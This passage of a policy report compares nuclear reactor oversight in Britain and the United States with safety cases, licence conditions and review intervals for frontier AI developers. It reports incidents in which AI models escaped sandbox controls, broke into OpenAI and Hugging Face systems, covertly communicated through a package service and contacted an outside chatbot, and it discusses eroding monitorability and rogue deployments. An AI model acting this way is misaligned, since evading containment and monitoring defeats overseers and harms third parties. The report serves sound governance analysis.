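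The NRC also revised its inspection of plants in the fourth column, requiring its staff to assess the company's safety culture themselves and to review an assessment by outsiders. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* records that the agency first used the revised inspection at Palo Verde, in Arizona, in October 2007. The new requirement would not have applied to Davis-Besse, which was in the first column.

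### How much the indicators reveal

Indicator results are rarely worse than green. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that fewer than 1% of results between 2001 and 2005 were worse than green. NRC staff calculate that the yearly average for such results was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

Every change from green in those last ten years involved a sudden disturbance to the plant's operation, such as an unplanned shutdown. Only the three indicators for initiating events measure such disturbances directly, so the other 13 public indicators seem to have stayed green at every American reactor for a decade. That may mean the reactors performed well, but the NRC cannot use an indicator that never changes colour to choose which plant to inspect.

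Published tests of whether a poor indicator predicts later trouble at the same plant are hard to find, and poor results are so rare that such a test would have little data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which sat on a panel that evaluated the pilot programme, considers the process better than its predecessor. But its *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* says only that the process should "in theory" catch decline early.

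Companies also know which numbers affect their rating. The shutdown indicator includes manual shutdowns, so an operator who stops the reactor as a precaution makes the station's record worse. A company that cares about its colour rating may therefore make its operators slightly slower to shut down the reactor, without breaking any rule.

Findings other than green have also become rarer, averaging about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than in 2000–2014. Staff attribute much of this to new equipment that makes any single failure less dangerous, and some to changes in how the NRC grades security. Extra backup pumps make a plant safer, but they also mean that a mechanic's mistake once graded white may now be graded green. The number of serious findings can therefore fall while the quality of maintenance stays the same.

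Two other trends are more convincing because they depend less on inspectors. The number of events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the first five years of the oversight process, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. American reactors seem to run more safely than they did in 2000, though these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the process.

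### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to find ways to make its inspections more efficient. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise the process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". From July 2025, inspectors examined the minimum number of items each procedure allowed instead of an average number. The larger changes followed on 25 March 2026, when the Commission approved its staff's proposals.

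Together these changes cut baseline inspection by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). NRC staff put the programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical site before the cuts. That would fall to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), or from about 50 forty-hour weeks of one inspector's time to about 31. Hours had fallen only about 7% in the previous 25 years. The NRC kept the seven cornerstones and the two resident inspectors at each plant.

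Engineering inspections, in which specialists look for hidden design flaws, were cut the most. They had averaged 280 hours a year. Staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year, but the Commission chose one every three years, or about 58 hours a year. Resident inspectors will take on some of the specialists' other work, and the Commission wants them trained for it. It also wants regional inspectors to be able to help with licensing as the agency's "resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing", according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

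The staff originally planned to design better indicators covering more of each cornerstone, then reduce inspection wherever the new indicators made it unnecessary. After meeting the industry, which said that the NRC already had enough plant data, they abandoned the wholesale revision of the indicators but reduced inspection anyway. They also ended the separate procedure for checking the companies' figures because it had rarely found an error that changed a plant's column, and they moved its important parts elsewhere.

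One of the cuts staff recommended was to the hours spent reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem at Davis-Besse. They cited survey data and the industry's performance. There is a case for this cut, since most American plants with vulnerable reactor lids have replaced them with ones made of more resistant alloys. But good performance may partly result from the inspections, and a company that expects fewer of them may become less careful.

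The NRC has also raised the threshold at which inspectors must record a failing as more than minor. Companies still have to correct smaller failings, but outsiders will see fewer of them. The NRC did not publish an internal objection to the new criteria.

Future inspection findings will be harder to interpret. Recorded findings were lowest in 2020 because the pandemic had disrupted inspections. They will probably fall again now that inspectors spend less time looking, and someone may take that as evidence for further cuts to inspection. The Commission can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. It has also asked for an assessment of the combined effect of its changes, apparently due in December 2028, when the reduced programme will have been running for more than two years.

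Security inspection is falling further, by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the companies will run the mock attacks that test their own guards, with the NRC watching. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists a further rule on "operational oversight", with a final version planned for March 2027.

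### Why there is no periodic safety review

Most countries that require reviews every ten years set no end date for a reactor's licence. An American licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it any number of times, for up to 20 years each time, if the owner applies. Chopra and colleagues explain that the NRC relies on inspection and continuing changes to its requirements instead of periodic reviews.

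The NRC argues that a plant's obligations keep changing throughout its life. If the NRC learns of a new danger, it can write a rule, order companies to act, or accept their written commitments. In March 2012, for example, one year after the Fukushima accident, it ordered companies to prepare every operating reactor for the loss of normal power and cooling in an extreme natural disaster. Under ten-yearly reviews alone, a plant that had just finished one might have waited nine more years for the next.

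The NRC explains that licence renewal is based on the principle that existing regulation keeps operating plants safe, with ageing as the exception. An applicant must therefore show how it will manage the ageing of parts such as the reactor vessel and concrete structures. It does not have to compare the whole design with the requirements for a new plant.

In 2010 a team of 20 experts from the IAEA examined the American system. To prepare for the visit, the NRC matched each of the 14 factors in the IAEA's review method to its own programmes. For the condition of equipment, it listed daily inspections by resident inspectors, visits by specialists and the performance indicators. The match was weaker for risk models, because companies did not have to keep theirs up to date. The experts suggested that the NRC learn from other countries' reviews, and the NRC agreed to a small pilot study, which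 Chopra and colleagues carried out.

The American system can cover every subject separately and still not assess the plant as a whole. Companies may make many changes without the NRC's approval if each one causes no more than a "minimal" increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Ten changes that each raised the likelihood by 5% would together raise it by 63%. In a periodic review, somebody has to assess the combined effect. A company that keeps its risk model current will probably notice the total increase, but the American process does not guarantee it.

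Rule-making can also be slow. By 2008, research for the NRC had shown that the metal casing around fuel could become brittle in an accident even if a reactor stayed within the existing limits on temperature and oxidation. Staff sent the Commission a rule to correct this in 2016, and the Commission returned it for more work in 2024. In July 2026, the NRC included the correction in a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, but only as a voluntary option.

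The NRC has not ignored the finding. It checks every year that reactors remain safe despite this gap, and says it will keep doing so for companies that do not adopt the new rule. But in 18 years a British station would go through at least one full review, in which the company would have to compare its fuel analysis with current knowledge. Sizewell B's third review showed that a company may not do this properly.

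The same proposal would allow renewed licences of up to 40 years, so a reactor could run for 80 years with a single renewal. A British reactor would have about seven full reviews in that time. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC argues that companies are detecting and fixing ageing problems in good time, and that Congress chose the original 40-year limit for financial and antitrust reasons rather than safety. The final rule is due in February 2027.

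### Old plants and new demands

An American plant has to meet its "current licensing basis", meaning the NRC requirements that apply to that plant plus the company's own binding commitments. Only the NRC or the company can change the basis, as the NRC did with its Fukushima order. If engineers develop a better standard for flood protection, an existing plant does not have to meet it until it is added to the basis. In a British review, the company has to compare its plant with the new standard and justify any gap.

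The backfit rule, in roughly its present form since the 1980s, limits the changes the NRC can require at existing plants. The NRC must normally show that a change would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the plant breaks an existing requirement or if the change is needed to protect the public adequately.

This nearly reverses the British burden of proof, because the American regulator must show why a company should do more, whereas a British company must show why it should not. In the earlier example, a modification cost £20 million and had an expected benefit of £3.6 million. At a disproportion factor of ten, a British company would have to make the change. The NRC could not normally require it, because the cost is more than five times the benefit.

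The American rule lets an owner invest in a plant knowing that officials cannot keep adding requirements for the sake of slight improvements. It also makes the NRC examine whether its ideas are worth the money. The drawback is that the NRC has to prove the case for a change, although it knows less about the plant than the owner does. It must first learn of a weakness and then put a value on fixing it, and the owner has little reason to help with either.

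In 2019, the NRC turned its post-Fukushima order into a permanent rule. An earlier draft would have required companies to protect their emergency equipment against floods and earthquakes based on scientists' latest estimates, but the Commission removed that requirement by three votes to two. ONR, by contrast, faulted EDF on this point at Sizewell B.

British and American rules may diverge further. American rules require companies to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a test similar to Britain's ALARP. According to POWER, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to remove that phrase from its regulations and rely on numerical limits, because it thinks the test has made companies too cautious about very small doses. British ministers make a similar complaint about ALARP, but they plan to keep it and define it more closely.

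The American system gets a company's attention faster. A white finding does so within months, while in Britain EDF could leave a flooding problem open for a decade. But British reviews are better at exposing weaknesses that break no rule and don't show up in any indicator.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure | The company proposes limits and standards in its safety case, and ONR judges them | The NRC sets thresholds and colours, and the company reports the numbers |
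| What triggers action | An inspector's judgement, a request for permission, or a shortfall in a review | A result that crosses a threshold, or a new rule or order |
| What people tend to miss | Decline between reviews, and improvements that slip for years | Hazards without an indicator, the combined effect of small changes, and gaps between an old design and current standards |
| What the regulator must know | Enough about each plant to find the flaw in its owner's argument | Enough about plants in general to choose the right measures in advance, and enough risk analysis to grade each finding |

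## Goal-setting conditions and safety cases for AI developers

Neither Britain nor the United States requires companies to hold a licence to train powerful AI models. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that governments license these companies or make them argue in writing that their models are safe, and many cite nuclear power as a precedent. The largest developers now follow parts of these proposals voluntarily, and California and the European Union have put other parts into law.

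### Where the proposals came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed requiring developers to hold a government licence to release the most capable models widely. They might also need one to develop such a model, since someone could steal or leak it before release. The licence could cover either the activity or the company. A British nuclear licence covers one company on one named site, which suits a reactor because it doesn't move. A developer can copy a trained model to data centres in several countries, so an AI licence would probably have to cover the whole company.

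In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it would not cause one even if it could, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Developers can test for inability fairly directly, but that argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, and the other three are much harder to support with evidence.

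*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles in law, closely supervising how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The law could then become more specific as people learn which precautions work. British nuclear guidance has also become more specific, though nobody planned it that way.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, gave a fuller account of what AI could borrow. They define a safety case much as ONR does, and cite ONR as a regulator that uses them. Reviewers should presume that a system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. To show what a case might contain, they sketched one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use:

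- The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year.
- The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need.
- The evidence includes test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much users could improve it after release.
- The case expires if the developer trains the model further using more than 10% of the computation in its original training.

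Buhl and colleagues did not claim that a case like this would be good enough, even for models of the time.

Later proposals went further. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build AI with broadly human abilities, and would require its engineers to present a safety case to the board at each of several set thresholds. The project would stop at any threshold where they could not make the case, even if the reason was that nobody yet knew how. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation, and recommends that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because the damage from an accident could exceed what the company could pay.

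*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, finds the writing on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" and notes that authors tend to recommend the systems they chose to study. Someone who thought nuclear regulation irrelevant to AI would probably not have written about it, so these authors' agreement is weak evidence.

People who work on nuclear applications are more doubtful. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes existing attempts to write safety cases for AI in dangerous industries as very limited, hard to extend and based on hypothetical systems. ONR has published principles on AI with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators, but these principles cover AI that operators use in nuclear plants (*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, 2025).

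The proposals described here mostly take the safety case and the numerical risk limit from nuclear power. They contain less about the rest of the British system, such as company procedures that become binding, hold points and the power to order a shutdown. None of them works through the British licence conditions.

### What developers have promised

Companies began publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to METR, the policies commonly include a timetable for testing models and conditions under which the company would halt development.

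A policy like this covers the whole company, whereas a safety case covers one model in one setting. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case also has to justify the policy itself. For example, if a company's policy allows it to release any model that scores below a set level on a test of hacking ability, the company has to show why a model just below that level is safe enough.

OpenAI tightened its controls after a serious failure in July 2026, when it was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

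On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for a kind of safety case that its staff should complete before starting or continuing a major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in nuclear power.

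卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The training team argues that it has trained the model to behave well, contained it securely and set up adequate monitoring. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training.

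The dissenting report is a good idea that many nuclear licensees could copy. Tim Kelly's list of safety-case failures included companies with too few people able to challenge a case, and OpenAI's guidelines assign that job to a named person. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and OpenAI was still introducing the system when it published the guidelines.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider process that divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The process closely resembles the staged safety cases of a British nuclear plant.

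Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own versions of the safety case. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level of capability, and before large-scale internal use of some models that could speed up AI research. In 2025, Anthropic argued in a published "risk report" that one of its models was very unlikely to sabotage the people using it, and METR reviewed the report.

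A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A nuclear licensee can ask ONR to relax a licence condition, but cannot relax one itself.

### What the law and the White House accord require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and tell the state about serious incidents. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

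California's law resembles the British requirement that a licensee "make and implement adequate arrangements", except that it does not require a developer's framework to be adequate. The state can punish a developer for failing to follow its framework but not for writing a weak one, although publishing a weak framework would expose the developer to criticism.

The EU's AI Act sets a goal by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice explains one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act binds every company that supplies such models in the EU.

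Companies that sign the Code must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept. They then send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why each model meets that standard and under what conditions the explanation would stop being valid. This report is very close to a safety case, although the Code does not use the term.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with both regimes. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases models that it uses internally. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a document like this may not cover one of the more dangerous stages of a model's life. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already warned that tests before release do nothing to catch misbehaviour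 during training or internal use.

British nuclear licensing starts much earlier, during construction. For AI, the equivalent would be the start of a large training run.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

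The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met them in early December to settle deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also set for January.

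The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone settles the standards the auditors would presumably apply. In an IAEA periodic review, by contrast, the company and the regulator agree the standards before the work starts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair because a company can usually replace an auditor it finds too strict.

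### Licence conditions compared with duties on AI developers

The matches in this table are approximate because nobody drafted the AI duties with the British conditions in mind. "Law" means a binding duty in California or the EU.

| British condition | Closest equivalent for AI developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case (LC14, LC23) | The EU requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk, and signatories of its Code justify each model in writing | Law in the EU; voluntary elsewhere |
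| Control of modifications (LC22) | Developers report on substantially modified models | Reporting is law; a regulator's power to hold the change is absent |
| Independent safety committee (LC13) | Internal advisory groups and board committees | Voluntary; a duty to tell a regulator when managers reject advice is absent |
| Operating limits (LC23) | Capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them | Following the published limits is law in California; the company chooses the limits |
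| Organisational capability (LC36) | The EU Code asks companies to give the people managing risk enough staff, money and computing power | Voluntary; control over reorganisations is absent |
| Ordered shutdown (LC31) | The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Law in the EU for released models; absent for training |
| Incident reporting (LC7) | Developers report serious incidents to California and the EU | Law |

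Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Managers can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A British nuclear licensee can also reject its safety committee's advice, but it has to tell ONR and explain why. A legislature could help by imposing the same duty on AI developers, at almost no cost and without deciding any technical question.

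An AI company can dissolve its safety team or move the staff to product work without asking anyone. At a nuclear site, ONR could halt such a change using LC36, the licence condition on organisational capability. A similar condition for AI developers would do less about resignations, and AI researchers change employers easily.

OpenAI has already built the equipment that a shutdown order would need. *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In an incident on 20 September, before OpenAI had described the system, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A fast shutdown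 system helps only if someone is willing to use it, and LC31 gives that decision to a regulator as well as the company.

### A retrained model, step by step

Suppose a developer released a model in March. In its safety case, the developer claimed that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, on the evidence that it had solved one of 40 difficult hacking tasks, against the developer's own limit of four. In June the developer retrained the model to improve its writing, using 6% as much computation as the original training. In October it used another 7% to teach the model to find and repair flaws in software.

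The company first has to classify the October change. Under the rule in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, neither retraining alone would need a new safety case, but together they add up to 13% and would need one. The rule usefully counts small changes together, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger, because brief training on the right material can teach a model a harmful skill.

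It is better to classify the change, like a plant modification, by how much harm could result if the engineers have misjudged it. A mistake about the model's writing style would do little harm, but if the company is wrong about the model's hacking ability, criminals could use it to attack hospitals. The October retraining therefore belongs in the highest category.

The company then repeats its tests, and the model solves 14 of the 40 tasks. This exceeds the limit, so the company can no longer argue that the model is incapable. It has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model.

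The company builds a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack, and testers make 3,000 attempts to get past it, all of which are blocked. If the filter's true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would block all 3,000 attempts only about 5% of the time, so the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower than that. But if criminals made 50,000 attempts in a year, up to 50 could still succeed. To show with the same confidence that the filter fails less than once in a million attempts, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

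Even that would assume that criminals behave like the testers, but someone who finds a way past the filter can share it with thousands of others. The company therefore decides to offer the full model only to security firms it has checked, and to give everyone else a version that refuses most hacking tasks.

Under British-style conditions, the new case would go through the company's internal checks and then to the regulator. The company's own procedures would contain two hold points. The regulator would have to agree before staff could use the model outside its contained research environment, and again before release. Outside that environment, the model might reach the internet and the company's source code. The regulator could make release depend on agreed tests, such as whether monitoring software catches the model when testers prompt it to misbehave.

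The regulator would also have to confirm that the company released the same model that was assessed. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours requiring approval for frontier models, warns that a company could deploy a different model from the approved one, leave out the required safeguards or secretly use a model internally. A digital fingerprint of the model's file would reveal a substitution but not a weakened filter, so inspectors would need access to the running system.

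After release, the company would have to watch for signs that the argument no longer holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes connecting the safety case to monitoring software, so that a violated assumption automatically reopens the affected part of the argument. For example, if someone published a way to bypass the filter, the company would have to justify the filter again.

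OpenAI has already gone through part of this process. In September 2026 it concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this put the model in the highest cybersecurity category of the company's own policy, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI itself classified the model and decided which safeguards would be enough.

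A nuclear station can plan around a hold of three months, the time ONR typically asks for, but that is a long delay for a developer that releases several models a year, so an AI regulator would be under strong pressure to decide faster. It could shorten the delay by reviewing the safety case during training and by holding only changes in the highest category.

### The case for goal-setting

Detailed rules about AI can quickly go out of date. OpenAI wrote most of the original version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and in August 2026 it called that version obsolete for models that can hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If Parliament had turned the framework into law in 2024, developers might now be spending time on tests that no longer matter. A duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable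 would still apply.

The counterargument is that only the wording of a goal-setting duty stays current, because somebody still has to decide what it requires of each new model, and a regulator that falls behind will accept whatever the company proposes. Some useful rules also depend very little on the technology. A law can require companies to keep records of what their models did, report break-ins within a fixed time and let safety staff write to the regulator. The British nuclear licence is also prescriptive about matters like these, such as the membership of the safety committee.

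The other main argument is based on the developer's knowledge. Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases work better than specific rules, including that companies know much more than the regulator and that experts cannot say which precautions would be sufficient. They think both are likely to be true of frontier AI. A regulator that wrote detailed rules for training these systems would have no experience of training them itself.

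But AI developers understand their product much less well than nuclear operators do. Engineers can use well-tested physics to calculate how a reactor will behave, and EDF was still wrong about how quickly its graphite would crack. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its internal workings. In the July incident, OpenAI's models used a service for storing software components as a message board, so that supposedly isolated copies could communicate. OpenAI began to respond only after the service had become unstable and failed. Even if developers know more about their models than anyone else, they may not know enough to write a sound safety case.

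Developers' limited knowledge of how to show that a model is safe is a problem for detailed rules as well as goal-setting conditions, since a regulator would know even less. It is a better argument for letting the regulator refuse permission. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and proposes that the project would have to wait until it could. Without such a requirement, a developer that cannot show its model is safe can describe the uncertainty in its report and release the model anyway.

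### The case against it

British nuclear inspectors settle most questions about safeguards by citing relevant good practice. AI has few established standards, so an inspector who asked a developer to follow good practice would often have nothing definite to cite. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how much remains unsettled, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases.

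Schuett and colleagues would reply that this is when principles are most useful, because detailed rules would write immature methods into law. The published safety policies also have a good deal in common, and a regulator could start there. But it should not treat a practice as good just because most companies follow it, since all the leading AI companies could be doing the same inadequate thing. It would have to be willing to reject a common practice, at least until there was some evidence that it worked.

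There is also no agreement on how much risk from AI is tolerable. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a figure of one in 10 million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, but only as an illustration. That figure matches the lower level that ONR proposes for nuclear accidents with 100 or more deaths. California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but does not set an acceptable probability for one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers show their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed thresholds, but has not specified the exact threshold or how developers would pass the check.

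Even an agreed number would be hard to use. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps fail, but AI developers have no comparable record of how often models help someone to build a biological weapon. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A calculated risk of one in 10 million would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

British experience suggests that regulation can begin without a numerical limit on risk. The courts applied the test of reasonable practicability decades before anyone published bands of tolerable risk. An inspector can ask an AI developer what more it could do and why it has not done so, without first agreeing on a probability of harm. A developer would struggle to explain, for example, why it had left out a cheap monitoring system that its competitors used. Regulators can secure obvious improvements this way, but they cannot use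 it to decide whether a model with every practicable safeguard is still too dangerous to build. An elected government should decide that, because the people at risk include many who will never use the model.

The shortage of expert regulators may be the most immediate obstacle. ONR needed 15 specialist assessments for a single review of Sizewell B. An AI regulator would need people who could find a flaw in a developer's argument, because otherwise the companies would in effect set their own standards. Developers pay such people far more than a government normally can.

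Buhl and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a fairly small team could cover them all. They also suggest a gradual start, in which developers submit safety cases before the regulator has any power to block a release. Officials would learn to assess the cases, and legislators could add powers if the risk justified them. This is sensible if legislators add the powers in time, but waiting for proof that models are dangerous may mean waiting for a serious accident.

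The auditors due under the White House accord could supply some of the missing expertise. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that selects and pays its auditor has some influence over it. ONR allows licensees to hire outside reviewers, but its own inspectors decide whether the safety case is good enough.

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in concluding that its system is safe, and may assume this from the start, as happened with the Nimrod. An AI developer may be under more pressure to reach that conclusion than a nuclear operator. An operator that shuts down a reactor loses income but can usually restart it later in much the same market. A developer that delays a model can lose customers and staff to a rival within months, and OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

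The usual argument for having a company write its own safety case is that it has the information. The important safeguard is that someone independent can reject the case. At Hunterston B, ONR had that power, and the reactor stayed shut until EDF had improved its analysis. OpenAI's dissenting reports and vetoes provide part of that check, but the people using them share the company's commercial interests and can lose their jobs. A legally required hold would also apply to competitors, so a cautious company would lose less by waiting. A single country could impose the hold only on companies within its jurisdiction, so developers elsewhere could carry on.

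## Review intervals and indicators for AI developers

When a regulator approves a model's release, it judges the safety case as it stands that day. The developer then retrains the model, connects it to new tools and gives it to more people, and each change can undermine the safety case. British nuclear licensees carry out a full safety reassessment about every ten years, while the American regulator monitors indicators and keeps inspectors at each plant. An AI regulator could borrow either method, but it would have to review much more often and would need indicators that reflected how safe the model is.

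### How fast an AI safety case goes out of date

The IAEA chose a ten-year review interval because several kinds of change build up at a reactor over about a decade. Each kind of change has a counterpart at an AI developer. The timescales in the last column are rough estimates.

| What changes | At a reactor | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Major work at shutdowns about 18 months apart | A new or retrained model every few weeks or months |
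| Methods and knowledge | Years between revisions of a standard | Months until models outgrow a test |
| Physical condition | Decades of slow ageing | No wear in the model, but people may find a way past its safeguards within days |
| Staff and organisation | Several years | One or two years |
| Surroundings | Years, as developers build nearby | Months, as the model gets new tools and users |

The product is the part of an AI developer that changes fastest. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November. At that rate, Google would release seven models in about 12 weeks. Sizewell B's refuelling shutdowns give EDF six or seven opportunities for major work in the ten years between periodic reviews.

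This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The four models may have enough in common that one safety case could cover most of what matters about them. Google also may not keep up this pace. But even at a quarter of that rate, a decade's worth of major changes would take less than a year.

Methods of supervision are also quickly becoming less effective. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take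 a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A safety case that assumed a model must write down its reasoning on hard problems would have needed revision as soon as AISI had this result.

Staff and organisation probably change most slowly, so a yearly check on them may be enough. The part of the case about a particular model needs review whenever the model changes.

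The IAEA allows up to three years to complete a reactor's safety review, by which time most AI models would be obsolete. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month examination of OpenAI's models. A developer working at Google's autumn pace would release about ten models in that time. A full review should therefore concentrate on what carries over from one model to the next, such as training methods, monitoring and security.

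### Intervals already in force

Lawmakers and companies have already settled on intervals of months rather than years:

| Source | Regular review | What brings it forward |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model, and assesses its safety framework every 12 | Grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds |
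| California's SB 53 | The company reviews its framework at least once a year, and sends the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report |
| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | A risk report every three to six months | Significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) | Tests after every three months of further training | A sixfold increase in effective computation |
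| OpenAI's first framework (2023) | No fixed interval | A doubling of effective computation |

These intervals are roughly 10 to 40 times shorter than the nuclear one, but the reviews are much narrower. Most cover one model or one policy document, and the company usually carries them out itself.

The closest AI equivalent of a full periodic safety review is the voluntary exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, so a regulator that relied on the finding for even a year would have been ignoring that forecast. METR tentatively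 planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous updates

A review with a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. But an AI company can train a model, use it internally and replace it between two review dates.

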